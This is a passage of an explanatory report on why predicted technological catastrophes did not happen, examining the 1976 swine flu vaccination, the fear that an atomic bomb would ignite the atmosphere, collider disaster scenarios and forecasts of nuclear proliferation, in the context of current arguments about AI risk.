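# What Prevented the Technological Catastrophes People Predicted

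## The question and the possible answers

Since the 1940s, scientists, engineers and governments have warned of technological catastrophes that did not happen. Physicists on the wartime atomic bomb project asked whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Officials later expected dozens of countries to acquire the bomb. In the 1970s, biologists worried that engineered microbes would escape from laboratories. In later decades, people feared that machines would copy themselves and that computers would fail together at the start of the year 2000. Why did none of these harms occur? The answer differs from case to case, and what we can learn about a new warning depends on it.

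Many people skip that step and reason that past alarms came to nothing, so the present one will too. Two writers made this argument about artificial intelligence in articles published on the same day in September 2026. The political scientist Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, lists a century of failed prophecies, including Hans Morgenthau's declaration in 1979 that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards nuclear war, and treats fear of AI as the next one. The columnist Marie Boran, in *Don't panic! It's always been like this!* (2026), describes past alarm over "grey goo" (tiny self-copying machines that consume the biosphere), "Frankenfood" (genetically modified crops) and, in newspapers, the first electronic computers. She predicts that someone will look back in 30 years on the Great AI Panic of the 2020s. The website Pessimists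 Archive collects old news clippings of alarm about new inventions, and the investor Marc Andreessen and the computer scientist Andrew Ng have both cited it against fears about AI.

When a harm doesn't occur, the record looks the same whether people prevented it or it was never possible. If H₁ is the harm that occurs when people take a precaution, and H₀ is the harm that would have occurred without it, then the effect of the precaution is H₀ − H₁. *Epidemiologic measures and policy formulation* defines an effect in this way, as a contrast between two possible actions in one population; if the two outcomes are equal, the action had no effect. But we can observe only one of the outcomes. If people take a precaution and a decade passes without harm, we know that H₁ is zero, but H₀ could still be anything from zero to a disaster.

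Medicine avoids this problem by using a comparison group. Suppose doctors vaccinate everyone in a trial and expose them to a suspect germ, and nobody falls ill. *How to gain evidence for causation in disease and therapeutic intervention* points out that this result doesn't show the germ is dangerous. Doctors can show that only if a second group, exposed without the vaccine, gets sick. Predicted technological catastrophes usually lack such a group because there is only one atmosphere and one world economy.

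Mueller presents the old fears as overblown, but also endorses a *New York Times* editorial's argument that society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to. The explanation matters for new fears of the same kind, which deserve less attention if the old ones were groundless. But if restraint kept people safe, somebody had to take the warning seriously first, and the absence of a catastrophe is a reason to do so again.

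### Five preventing causes

A preventing cause is whatever kept a predicted harm from happening. Five kinds of cause cover the cases in this report, and one case may involve several.

*Deliberate prevention* is action that people take because of the warning, such as a law, a treaty, a voluntary rule or a repair. For example, a plumber warns that a corroded pipe will burst, the owner replaces it, and the kitchen doesn't flood. *Regulation* is deliberate prevention backed by law, treaty or funding conditions.

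*Technical difficulty* means that nobody could build the dangerous technology, or that only a few could, and slowly. *Market economics* means that builders could have made it but lost interest because it was not worth the cost to them, regardless of its dangers. The two causes overlap, since enough money solves many engineering problems.

A warning rests on a *faulty premise* when it depends on a false belief about how the world works, so the harm would not have happened even if everyone had ignored the warning. For example, a child whose grandmother believes that swimming after lunch causes drowning can swim after lunch and come home safely. The remaining possibility is *luck*, where the harm could have happened and nothing reliably prevented it, but by chance it didn't occur, as when a driver falls asleep and drifts across the road while no other cars are coming.

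In hindsight, people easily confuse the last two answers, a false premise and luck, because neither required anyone to do anything. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture expected southern corn leaf blight, a crop disease, to return and ruin much of the harvest, so it had more corn planted. The blight did return, but without the devastation of the year before, probably because the weather had changed. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, class this as a false positive, but the danger was real, and by their own account the weather averted it. When only luck prevents a catastrophe, the same danger could cause harm the next year, which isn't true when the prediction rested on a false premise.

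### Testing a supposed cause

We can choose among the five answers with the *counterfactual test*, by considering whether the harm would have happened without one of the supposed preventing causes. *Questions on causality and responsibility arising from an outbreak of Pseudomonas aeruginosa* gives the example of a patient who would not have caught hepatitis if the needle had been clean. It also notes that the answer can be a matter of probability, as is usual with rare disasters. A precaution that cuts the risk of a disaster from 10% to 2% does a lot of good, but even without it there would be no disaster nine times out of ten.

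Checking the order of events often settles most of the question. Reactor building in the United States had already declined before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, mainly because of market economics, though some critics of precaution blame public fear after the accident for ending it. By late 1975, according to Hansen and Tickner, utilities had deferred 122 of 191 planned or unfinished reactors and cancelled nine more, and from 1975 to 1978 they ordered only 11. Borrowing had become expensive and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than forecast. Public opposition also played a part.

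Dates help less when causes overlap. If a warehouse has sprinklers and a night watchman, and either would have stopped a fire, then removing only one changes nothing. Someone using the test carelessly would conclude that neither mattered, so one has to remove both. Causes can also act in sequence. If a technology is hard to build, governments might, for example, have ten years to write a treaty, which is in force by the time the technology becomes easy to build. Difficulty and regulation then both deserve credit, because the difficulty gave governments time to regulate.

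The estimated effect of a cause also depends on what one assumes would have happened in its place. For example, vaccinating a whole country can be compared with doing nothing or with making the vaccine and keeping it in a warehouse, and the two comparisons give different estimates of its effect.

### The prevention paradox

Successful prevention removes the evidence that the warning was right. This is the *prevention paradox*, in the sense that the German virologist Christian Drosten gave the phrase during the coronavirus pandemic. As Business Insider's *Germany's coronavirus lead said the country's restrictions worked so well* (2020) reported, Drosten worried that Germany had contained the virus well enough for the public to think the government had overreacted. (The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose had described a different paradox under that name: a measure can bring large benefits to a population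 while offering little to each person in it, as *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* explains.)

Drosten's paradox explains why people forget good precautions. It isn't evidence that a given precaution was good, because defenders of a useless one can cite it too. Citing it fails to justify the US government's response to swine flu in 1976.

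### A worked example: swine flu in 1976

The influenza episode is useful here even though influenza is not a technology. Doctors dated almost every step of it, so the result of the counterfactual test is unusually clear.

In January 1976 new recruits crowded into Fort Dix, an Army training camp in New Jersey, and many fell ill. Most had the ordinary flu of that winter, but by 13 February three laboratories had identified a swine influenza virus in a few of them. Gaydos, Top and colleagues (2006), in *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976*, count 13 soldiers who became seriously ill from the swine virus, one of whom died. They estimate from antibodies in stored and fresh blood samples that it infected about 230 recruits, or about 142 on a stricter count.

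*The Swine Flu Affair*, a study by Neustadt and Fineberg that the US health secretary commissioned afterwards, describes the experts' main reasons for worry. The virus had apparently passed from person to person, among soldiers with no link to pigs. Nobody under 50 was likely to have specific antibodies against it. Its surface proteins differed from those of the flu then in circulation, and leading specialists assumed that a pandemic always follows such a change. It also resembled the virus of 1918, which had killed some 20 million people by the estimate the study cites.

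Two theories also suggested that a pandemic was due. On 13 February the influenza specialist Edwin Kilbourne warned in the *New York Times* that pandemics arrived every eleven years, in 1946, 1957 and 1968, and that another was coming soon. The second theory held that old strains return after 60 or 70 years, so the 1918 strain might be about to return.

On 10 March the committee that advised the government on vaccines recommended immunisation. David Sencer, then director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), and Millar recall in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006) that for once there seemed to be time to make a vaccine before the flu season. But the decision had to be made soon, because manufacturers grew vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs, had just finished the year's production, and would normally now slaughter the roosters. One committee member wanted to stockpile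 the vaccine and wait. According to one account that Hansen and Tickner cite, Sencer and others thought that distribution would then take too long. On 24 March President Gerald Ford announced that the government would offer the vaccine to the whole population, and Congress appropriated $135 million.

Vaccination began on 1 October, after delays over children's doses and the manufacturers' demand that the government cover them against lawsuits. The programme reached about 45 million people in ten weeks. Doctors then began to report cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder that often paralyses and sometimes kills, among vaccinated people. By mid-December the CDC knew of 107 cases, six of them fatal. Hansen and Tickner give a rate of one case per 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million among everyone else. The government suspended the programme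 on 16 December, and mass vaccination never resumed.

A nationwide search then found many more cases. *Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program* (1979) reports 1,098 patients who fell ill between October and the end of January, 532 of whom had recently received the vaccine. *Vaccine Hesitancy* reports an excess of one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, which comes to about 450 cases among 45 million people. It adds that later research on the link has been inconsistent.

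Gaydos and colleagues conclude that the virus disappeared in February, before the vaccine committee had met on the matter and more than seven months before the first injection. The last identified swine flu patient at Fort Dix entered hospital on 9 February. Investigators tested 39 recruits who arrived in the last week of that month, tested them again five weeks later, and found no sign of infection. No laboratory ever isolated the virus from anyone outside the camp.

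Without the vaccine, the events of February would have been the same, because vaccination had not yet begun. Nor does vaccination explain why the virus did not return in the winter, even if it had still been spreading undetected. Only about a fifth of Americans had the injection, and swine flu did not reappear that winter anywhere in the world. The well over 150 million unvaccinated Americans are, for once, something close to a comparison group, and they did not catch it either. H₀ and H₁ were both zero, so the programme gets no credit for the outcome.

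The better explanation is that the forecast rested on a faulty premise. Dowdle, who had run the CDC laboratory that identified the virus, shows in *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* (2006) that the eleven-year cycle depended on misclassifying the flu of 1947 as a new pandemic type. Without 1947, the recognised pandemics began in 1890, 1918, 1957 and 1968, at irregular intervals of 28, 39 and 11 years. A virus of the same broad family did spread worldwide in 1977, but this doesn't support the forecast, because the virus matched a laboratory strain from 1950–51 and Dowdle attributes its return to probable human negligence.

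The other false belief was that any new strain that spreads between people will cause a pandemic. The Fort Dix strain spread poorly, even in a packed barracks in midwinter. *Estimates of the reproduction number for seasonal, pandemic, and zoonotic influenza* reports that each infected person there passed the virus on to an average of 1.2 others, barely above the level of one at which an outbreak stops growing. *The Modes of Evolutionary Emergence of Primal and Late Pandemic Influenza Virus* cites a proposal that the virus ran out of susceptible people. Luck may also have helped, because the Army routinely kept new recruits within their companies for two weeks and on the post for four to limit everyday respiratory infections. That rule may have helped contain the new strain, though no one can test this by repeating the outbreak in a city.

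A *false alarm* is a warning of a harm that would not have occurred even without precautions. On this evidence the swine flu warning was one, but the decision to vaccinate was not foolish. Dowdle reports that in April and May 1976 a panel of 15 scientists put the probability of further outbreaks at 0.10 and expected any epidemic to resemble those of 1957 and 1968 rather than 1918. The 1957 and 1968 epidemics had killed about 70,000 and 33,000 Americans and cost $7 billion and $3.9 billion, respectively. Multiplying by 0.10 gives an expected loss of 3,300 to 7,000 lives and $390 million to $700 million, compared with an appropriation of $135 million. This calculation overstates the programme's expected benefit because it assumes a perfect vaccine and counts any outbreak as a full epidemic.

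The participants have never agreed on whether immediate vaccination was right. Kilbourne, in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*, still defends it over stockpiling. Sencer and Millar hold that it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake, though they concede that the decision to start deserves "serious question and debate". Neustadt and Fineberg fault the specialists for overconfidence in theories built on little evidence, and the planners for failing to prepare for second thoughts. That last criticism seems the strongest, because by 7 April three months had passed with no further spread anywhere, and a stockpile would have kept much of the protection without giving anyone Guillain-Barré syndrome.

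### What a set of famous cases can show

Estimating how often alarms are false requires more than one false alarm. It requires a *reference class*, the set of past cases to which one compares a new case, and a *base rate*, how often an outcome occurred in that class. If 30 of 100 comparable warnings came true, the base rate is 30%. How useful that number is depends on the choice of class. Mueller compares AI with predictions of world war, Boran compares it with modified tomatoes, and someone else could choose tobacco and leaded petrol.

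On the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander objects to the usual practice of citing a past false alarm. Anyone who looks for a false alarm will find one, whatever the true rate, so the example provides almost no information. The argument would work only if groundless panics outnumbered neglected dangers, and Alexander doubts that anyone has shown they do. Even a fairly chosen example would matter little compared with direct evidence about the technology in question. Alexander finds the same weakness in a favourite argument of the other side, that Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. That example shows that experts can be wrong about what is impossible, which hardly anyone had denied.

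The following cases are famous ones in which informed people predicted a specific harm and enough evidence survives to test the possible causes against one another. They are not a random sample or a systematic survey, such as Hansen and Tickner's review of 88 alleged false alarms, which confirmed that four were false. Nearly all are catastrophes that did not occur, so they leave out most of the warnings that came true and cannot show how often warnings come true. Fame probably skews the selection further, because a widely publicized warning is more likely to provoke a response, and a response leaves minutes, treaties and memoirs for historians to find. The cases also leave out harms that obscure engineers prevented without publicity and, for the very largest dangers, any outcome that would have left nobody to record it.

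## Igniting the atmosphere and collider disasters: fears tested by calculation

Physicists who feared that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere could not settle the question by trial and error, because ignition would have killed everyone. They had to settle it by calculation.

The fear that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere came up in 1942 at the University of California, Berkeley, where J. Robert Oppenheimer and a few other theorists were studying whether a fission bomb would work. Fission splits heavy nuclei such as uranium. Edward Teller was already more interested in fusion, which joins light nuclei and releases far more energy, and he hoped to start it with the heat of a fission bomb. In a 1991 interview reprinted by the journalist Horgan (2023) in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, Hans Bethe recalled that Teller came into the office one day and asked what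 the bomb would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei can also fuse. If the bomb made the air hot enough, each burning layer might ignite the next until the whole atmosphere had burned.

Oppenheimer took the train to tell Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) dates the trip to the summer of 1942. Philip Ball, in Nautilus, gives July 1943, which is hard to reconcile with Bethe's memory of the Berkeley meeting. While Oppenheimer was away, Bethe calculated whether two nitrogen nuclei, which repel each other because both are positively charged, could get close enough to react, and found it "incredibly unlikely". Teller's estimate had rested on some unjustified assumptions. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so, as Wiescher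 and Langanke point out, the physicists could not yet call ignition impossible. Teller acknowledged this uncertainty in an October 1945 letter to Enrico Fermi, writing that the risk had been greater at the first test because the conclusions then rested on longer extrapolations from known facts.

### The energy balance in LA-602

The best-known version of the argument is LA-602, a classified report that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote for Los Alamos National Laboratory in August 1946, a year after that test. Wherever they lacked a measurement, they chose the most dangerous value they could defend. Bethe recalled that Konopinski had already done good calculations during the war.

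A fire in the air can spread only if each newly heated region produces energy faster than it loses it. The three physicists therefore compared these two rates at every temperature.

They first estimated how much energy the reactions would produce. Oxygen and argon nuclei are much more stable than nitrogen, so nitrogen was the main danger. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and break up into magnesium and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus), releasing 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), and they assumed that every reaction released that much. The reaction rate also depends on the *cross-section*, the effective target area that one nucleus presents to another. For nitrogen they used the full geometrical size of the nuclei, about 2 barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres), as if any two nuclei that touched would fuse. They did the calculation once with that area at all speeds and once with the chance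 of fusion falling at low speeds, as George Gamow's theory of electrical repulsion predicted. They also checked whether hydrogen in steam from the oceans, or fragments from the first reactions, could keep the reaction going, and found that neither added much.

Energy escapes mainly through electrons. Hot nuclei pass energy to the electrons around them, and the electrons emit X-rays as they swerve past nuclei. Air is transparent to those X-rays, so they carry the energy away. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller called the ratio between the two rates the safety factor:

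safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy production

"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" compares the energy that burning air would lose with the energy it would produce. The fire dies out if the ratio of loss to production is above 1. The paper found that the ratio stays above 1 at every temperature but shrinks as the air gets hotter, which it called disquieting. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in a comment reproduced by the journalist John Horgan, gives the lowest value as about 1.6.

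That thin margin applies only at a temperature near 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees. In an article for the public, Bethe (1946) put the temperature of the air around an atomic bomb at roughly a million degrees. A bomb would also have to heat a sphere of air more than 50 metres in radius, so that the fragments deposit their energy before flying out of the hot region. Heating that much air to 10 MeV would take the energy from completely fissioning more than a thousand tonnes of bomb material. In a still larger fireball, the X-rays would collide with hot electrons on their way out and carry off even more energy.

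LA-602 nevertheless ends cautiously. It could not exclude "some other less simple mode of burning", and it warned that even a fire that died within a few hundred metres might contaminate the atmosphere catastrophically. It called for further work because the argument was complex and lacked experiments to support it.

Bethe's public article included a check that did not depend on the details of LA-602. The elements abundant in air and water are also abundant in stars, whose centres reach about 20 million degrees. If their nuclei reacted readily at such temperatures, the stars would have used them up or would shine much more brightly. A star sustains fusion because its radiation takes so long to escape, whereas a small hot volume of air or water loses its heat almost at once. By Bethe's figures, even the most probable reactions at stellar temperatures would release energy at least 10²⁶ times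 too slowly to replace that heat. Bethe treated the stars only as supporting evidence because astronomers inferred their internal temperatures partly from theory.

Before the first hydrogen bomb test, Teller asked Gregory Breit's group to redo the atmospheric ignition calculation from first principles, and the group reached essentially the same conclusion. In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the missing cross-sections. According to Wiescher and Langanke, the measurements showed that nitrogen fuses less readily than LA-602 had assumed, and the experimenters did not know at the time why anyone wanted the data.

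When the radiation physicist H. C. Dudley revived the fear that a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere in 1975, Lawrence Livermore Laboratory tested it with simulations on modern computers. In *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*, the laboratory's director, Batzel (1975), describes a simulated 375-megaton explosion in air. The simulation assumed that nitrogen nuclei were several times as reactive as their geometrical size would allow, yet the reactions stopped after adding less than 2.5% to the bomb's energy. A simulated ocean did not burn even when the programmers replaced all its water with heavy water, a far better fusion fuel.

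### The three-in-a-million story

People often say that Compton accepted a three-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The figure comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck in a newspaper supplement, *The American Weekly*. In Buck's account, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Compton would have stopped the project if the calculated chance of vaporising the earth was above approximately three in a million, and the calculation gave slightly less. Retellings have garbled the figure further. Horgan gives one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

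There are good reasons to distrust the number. Ball notes in Nautilus that many of Compton's quotes in the article repeat a 1956 memoir almost word for word, and wonders how much of the interview took place. According to Ball, Bethe thought Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. Bethe wrote in reply to Dudley that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities". LA-602 supports Bethe, because it compares two rates and does not produce a probability. To get one, somebody would have had to judge how likely the comparison was to be wrong.

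However, Wellerstein suspects that Bethe was sick of the subject by the 1990s and played down the concern that had lingered in 1945. Bethe himself said that Compton never saw the later calculations and kept worrying. If Compton gave the figure of three in a million at all, he probably meant it as the highest risk that would have been tolerable. Even that was a strange thing for a few physicists to decide among themselves, since about 2.3 billion people were alive and a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone equals an expected loss of some 7,000 lives.

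### Castle Bravo

Eight years after LA-602, designers at the same laboratory badly miscalculated the yield of a hydrogen bomb. The United States exploded it at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954, in a test called Castle Bravo. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons, and Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives 5 to 6. The actual yield was 15 megatons. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

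The fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers expected lithium-6, about 40% of the lithium, to produce tritium, which fuses easily. They treated the rest, lithium-7, as nearly inert, but the explosion's fast neutrons broke it up too, producing more tritium. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) cites the test as a failure of the model rather than the theory, because the designers understood the physics involved but left out a reaction that mattered.

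The error, a factor of about two and a half, is larger than the 1.6 margin in LA-602. If Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had underestimated energy production by as much, their own figures would have allowed the air to burn at 10 MeV. However, the Bravo team wanted the most likely yield, so an omission directly affected its estimate, whereas LA-602 set an upper limit using values chosen to overstate the danger. Its narrow margin also applied only at a temperature about 100,000 times higher than a bomb of the time could produce in the air around it. But worst-case values for the reactions included in a calculation can't account for a reaction left out. Evidence against that possibility had to come from elsewhere, from the stars and later from the accelerator at Oak Ridge.

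### Black holes, strangelets and vacuum decay

Particle colliders, which drive beams of particles into each other at close to the speed of light, revived the fear of accidentally ending the world, with less established physics to settle it than before. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Busza et al., 1999) examined three possible disasters before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven in New York State. A collision might create a black hole that swallowed the earth. It might trigger *vacuum decay*. If empty space is not in its lowest energy state, a disturbance could start a bubble of lower-energy vacuum that expands at the speed of light and destroys everything it reaches. Or a collision might produce a *strangelet*, a lump of matter containing strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks of ordinary nuclei. A stable, negatively charged strangelet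 could attract nuclei and convert them one after another until the whole planet was strange matter.

Theorists disagreed widely about the properties of strange matter, so they could not rule out a strangelet disaster by calculating from theory, as Bethe had done for the ignition of nitrogen. Instead they looked for places where similar collisions had already happened naturally. The Moon has survived billions of years of being struck by cosmic rays, fast particles from space, often at energies beyond those of any collider.

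This cosmic-ray argument has a gap because a cosmic ray that hits a nucleus at rest sends debris onward, perhaps too fast to react with anything, while two beams meeting head-on can leave debris almost still. In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) therefore considered cosmic rays that hit each other in open space. Magnetic fields in the galaxy would slow any resulting strangelets, new stars would absorb them, and dangerous ones would make stars explode more often than astronomers observe. They put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation. They conceded that someone could always invent a hypothesis that avoids this conclusion, for instance that strange matter is stable only below the mass of the earth, so that a converted star would have only a small, undetected strange core, but they thought such fine-tuning exceedingly contrived.

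*Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) recounts that advances in string theory undermined the 1999 assumptions about why accelerators could not make black holes, so the safety argument had to change. If space has extra dimensions, gravity may be strong enough at tiny distances for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, near Geneva, to make microscopic black holes. Most physicists expected these to evaporate immediately by Hawking radiation. Critics asked why safety should depend on Hawking radiation when some physicists had proposed using the collider to test whether it exists.

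Giddings and Mangano (2008) answered with a layered argument in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, which Ord and colleagues set out. Several physical theories imply that small black holes decay quickly. If they don't, cosmic rays would have made them too, and any that kept an electric charge would have slowed down and lodged inside the earth long ago. A dangerous black hole would therefore have to lose its charge quickly without evaporating, which current physics makes unlikely. Even such a black hole would take longer than the earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet if the extra dimensions of space are smaller than about 20 nanometres. If they are larger, cosmic rays would have left black holes in white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even neutral ones. Those black holes would have destroyed the stars long before they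 reached the ages astronomers observe.

The *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) reached the same conclusion on black holes, and found that data from RHIC had strengthened the case against strangelets. The analysis has to be repeated for more powerful colliders. *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider* (Sokolov and Pshirkov, 2016) repeated it for a proposed one.

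### Survival as evidence

The Moon's survival is weaker evidence of collider safety than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, point out that observers can exist only where no catastrophe has struck. Even if most planets were destroyed early, every observer would live on one that was not. This bias is called an observation selection effect. RHIC had been running for five years before anyone corrected its safety case for this bias.

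Tegmark and Bostrom avoid this problem by using the date the earth formed, about 9 billion years after the Big Bang. If catastrophes frequently wiped out whole regions of space, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before the destruction arrived. The earth formed late, so such catastrophes must be rare. They calculate, with 99.9% confidence, that the natural rate is at most one per billion years, or 10⁻⁹ per year. Earlier work had shown that accelerators add less than a thousandth to the natural risk, which limits the risk from accelerators to at most 10⁻¹² per year.

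*Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* replies that the date of the earth's formation gives no information about the rate. The inference seems to work only if the catastrophes also stop planets from forming afterwards, which most of the proposed mechanisms wouldn't do. If the reply is right, the figure of 10⁻¹² has no support. The argument from white dwarfs still holds, because people on a lucky planet could see that the old white dwarfs were missing. Nobody could detect vacuum decay this way, since a bubble expanding at the speed of light gives no warning.

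### The chance that the argument is wrong

By 2008, then, experts had twice needed to repair the case for collider safety. Ord and colleagues asked how much such repairs should lower confidence in a very small reported risk. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety report supplies only P(X | A), the chance of disaster if its own argument holds. Suppose it gives one in a billion. Suppose also that one such argument in a thousand has a serious flaw, and that when the argument is flawed the chance of disaster is again one in a thousand. Then

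P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁶

or a thousand times the reported figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so a smaller reported figure hardly helps. Mangano once spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ for an LHC disaster, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Putting that into the formula in place of 10⁻⁹ still gives about one in a million.

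Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received the scrutiny of the best ones, so a flaw rate of one in a thousand is not a pessimistic guess. They count around 30 steps in the strangelet analysis of Dar and colleagues. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the analysis would have about a 0.3% chance of containing an error, far above the two in a billion risk of disaster it reports.

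The weak point is P(X | not A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, which nobody knows how to estimate. A flawed argument does not make an experiment dangerous. If we set this term at one in a billion instead of one in a thousand, the total falls back to about one in a billion. Ord and colleagues admit that their numbers are illustrative, but they think those who call the collider safe should have to justify a low value. If society would tolerate an expected 1,000 deaths from the LHC, and the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%.

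The best remedy is to add arguments that don't share assumptions. Three independent arguments, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, would all fail only once in a billion cases. Real arguments overlap, so the gain is smaller, but it still makes Giddings and Mangano's case, which rests on several arguments, more reassuring than any single tiny probability. The case against atmospheric ignition also rests on several arguments. For the air to burn, LA-602 would have to be wrong by a large factor in the dangerous direction, and the evidence from the stars, the Oak Ridge cross-sections and the Livermore simulations would all have to mislead in the same direction.

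### A premise refuted in advance

The counterfactual test shows that the calculations did not prevent a catastrophe. The first atomic bomb would not have ignited the nitrogen in the atmosphere even if Bethe had never done them. The fear rested on the faulty premise that a bomb could make air release energy faster than it radiates energy away. Physicists found the error before the bomb test, though the measurements that changed the conclusion from "incredibly unlikely" to "impossible" came later. In 1976, by contrast, the premises behind the swine flu forecast proved wrong only after the government had vaccinated 45 million people.

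Physicists could test the fear of igniting the atmosphere by calculation because it came down to one quantity, the ratio of energy lost to energy produced. Laboratories could measure or theorists could bound everything in that ratio, and the energies involved were below those of ordinary experiments, where Bethe considered extrapolation safe. Nitrogen's behavior also doesn't depend on human decisions. Collider risks can't be reduced to a single ratio, and the case for safety relies on the survival of old stars and on theories that may change. This leaves more room for doubt, even though the disasters are very probably impossible.

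Bethe ended the 1946 article by saying that some scientists might see a remote chance that their theories were false, but all would agree that there was an "immeasurably greater danger" of nations failing to settle their differences before a war with atomic weapons. That danger depended on what governments would do, and Bethe offered no calculation for it.

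## The spread of nuclear weapons

Nobody could calculate whether a country such as Sweden would build a nuclear bomb, so governments had to rely on forecasts. Most forecasters expected proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries, to go much further than it has. Early in 1963 four countries had the weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. In 2026 nine countries have them, with the addition of China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the ones they inherited when the Soviet Union broke up.

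### The forecasts

*Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009) reviews six decades of forecasts about the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1957 US intelligence agencies judged that Canada, France and Sweden could each make nuclear weapons within ten years without outside help. They thought Sweden would probably have its first weapon in about 1961, as Potter (2010) notes in *The NPT & the sources of nuclear restraint*. In 1960 the CIA estimated that Sweden was seven or eight years from having a bomb.

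In February 1963 the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, sent President John F. Kennedy a memorandum warning that eight more countries might acquire nuclear weapons within a decade, and that many others might follow if production costs fell by a factor of two to five. A month later Kennedy told reporters that he saw the possibility of a world in the 1970s in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations" had nuclear weapons, a remark quoted in *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Yusuf and others report this as 15 to 25 new nuclear states, but Kennedy was giving a total, and called it a possibility.

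Some outside experts went further. Leonard Beaton, a British writer who had been one of the few optimists in 1962, suggested in 1966 that there could be 32 nuclear states by 1995. After India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, the CIA listed ten more countries with the potential and incentive to do the same, and could recommend little more than delaying them and spacing them out. Yusuf calculates that the world would have at least 19 nuclear powers if every leading suspect of those sixty years had built nuclear weapons.

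### Capacity and intent

Yusuf argues that forecasters erred mainly by inferring intent from technical capacity. In 1960 the National Planning Association, an American research group, scored countries on their industry and technology and concluded that 12 of them could make a few plutonium bombs within five years. That year the British politician Denis Healey wrote that no country able to build the bomb had yet resisted doing so. He was generalising from four cases, and Canada was already a counterexample.

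The 1963 memorandum was better than its reputation, because it graded motivation separately. Lavoy (2004), in *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation*, reproduces its table, which gives a date for the first test of eight countries that had not yet held one. (Both Lavoy and Yusuf name a slightly different eight in their text, with Australia and South Africa in place of Canada and Italy.)

| Country | Years to first test, as estimated in 1963 | Motivation, as graded in 1963 | What happened |
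|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0–1 | high | tested in 1964 |
| Canada | 1–2 | very low | no weapon |
| Israel | 2–3 | moderate to high | undeclared weapons, probably by 1967 |
| Sweden | 2–3 | unclear | no weapon |
| India | 4–5 | low, but depends on China | tested in 1974 |
| West Germany | 4–5 | moderate | no weapon |
| Italy | 5–6 | low | no weapon |
| Japan | 5–6 | very low, but depends on China | no weapon |

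The motivation column was a better guide than the dates. The two countries with the highest grades built the bomb, and so did India, after China had tested one. Going by the dates alone, a reader would have expected Canada to build a bomb before Israel. Kennedy's public remark, which is the part of the forecast that people remember, left the motives out.

Yusuf's diagnosis fits the early forecasts, which concentrated on rich industrial countries, better than the later ones. The CIA's 1975 list named Taiwan, South Korea, Pakistan, Argentina, Brazil, Libya, South Africa, Iran, Egypt and Spain. Six of the ten (South Korea, Pakistan, Brazil, Libya, South Africa and Iran) also appear in the best-known list of countries that at some point decided to pursue a bomb. The analysts were therefore right about the intentions of more than half, yet only Pakistan and South Africa succeeded. Something other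 than a lack of interest must explain why countries like the other four did not get the bomb.

The warnings also prompted governments to act. Lavoy describes how the Kennedy administration negotiated a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, partly to make new weapons programmes costlier and less legitimate. It also promoted a shared Atlantic nuclear force, which was never created, to reduce West Germany's desire for its own, and it considered bombing China's nuclear sites. The prevention paradox may therefore apply to these forecasts too.

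### Designing a bomb and fuelling it

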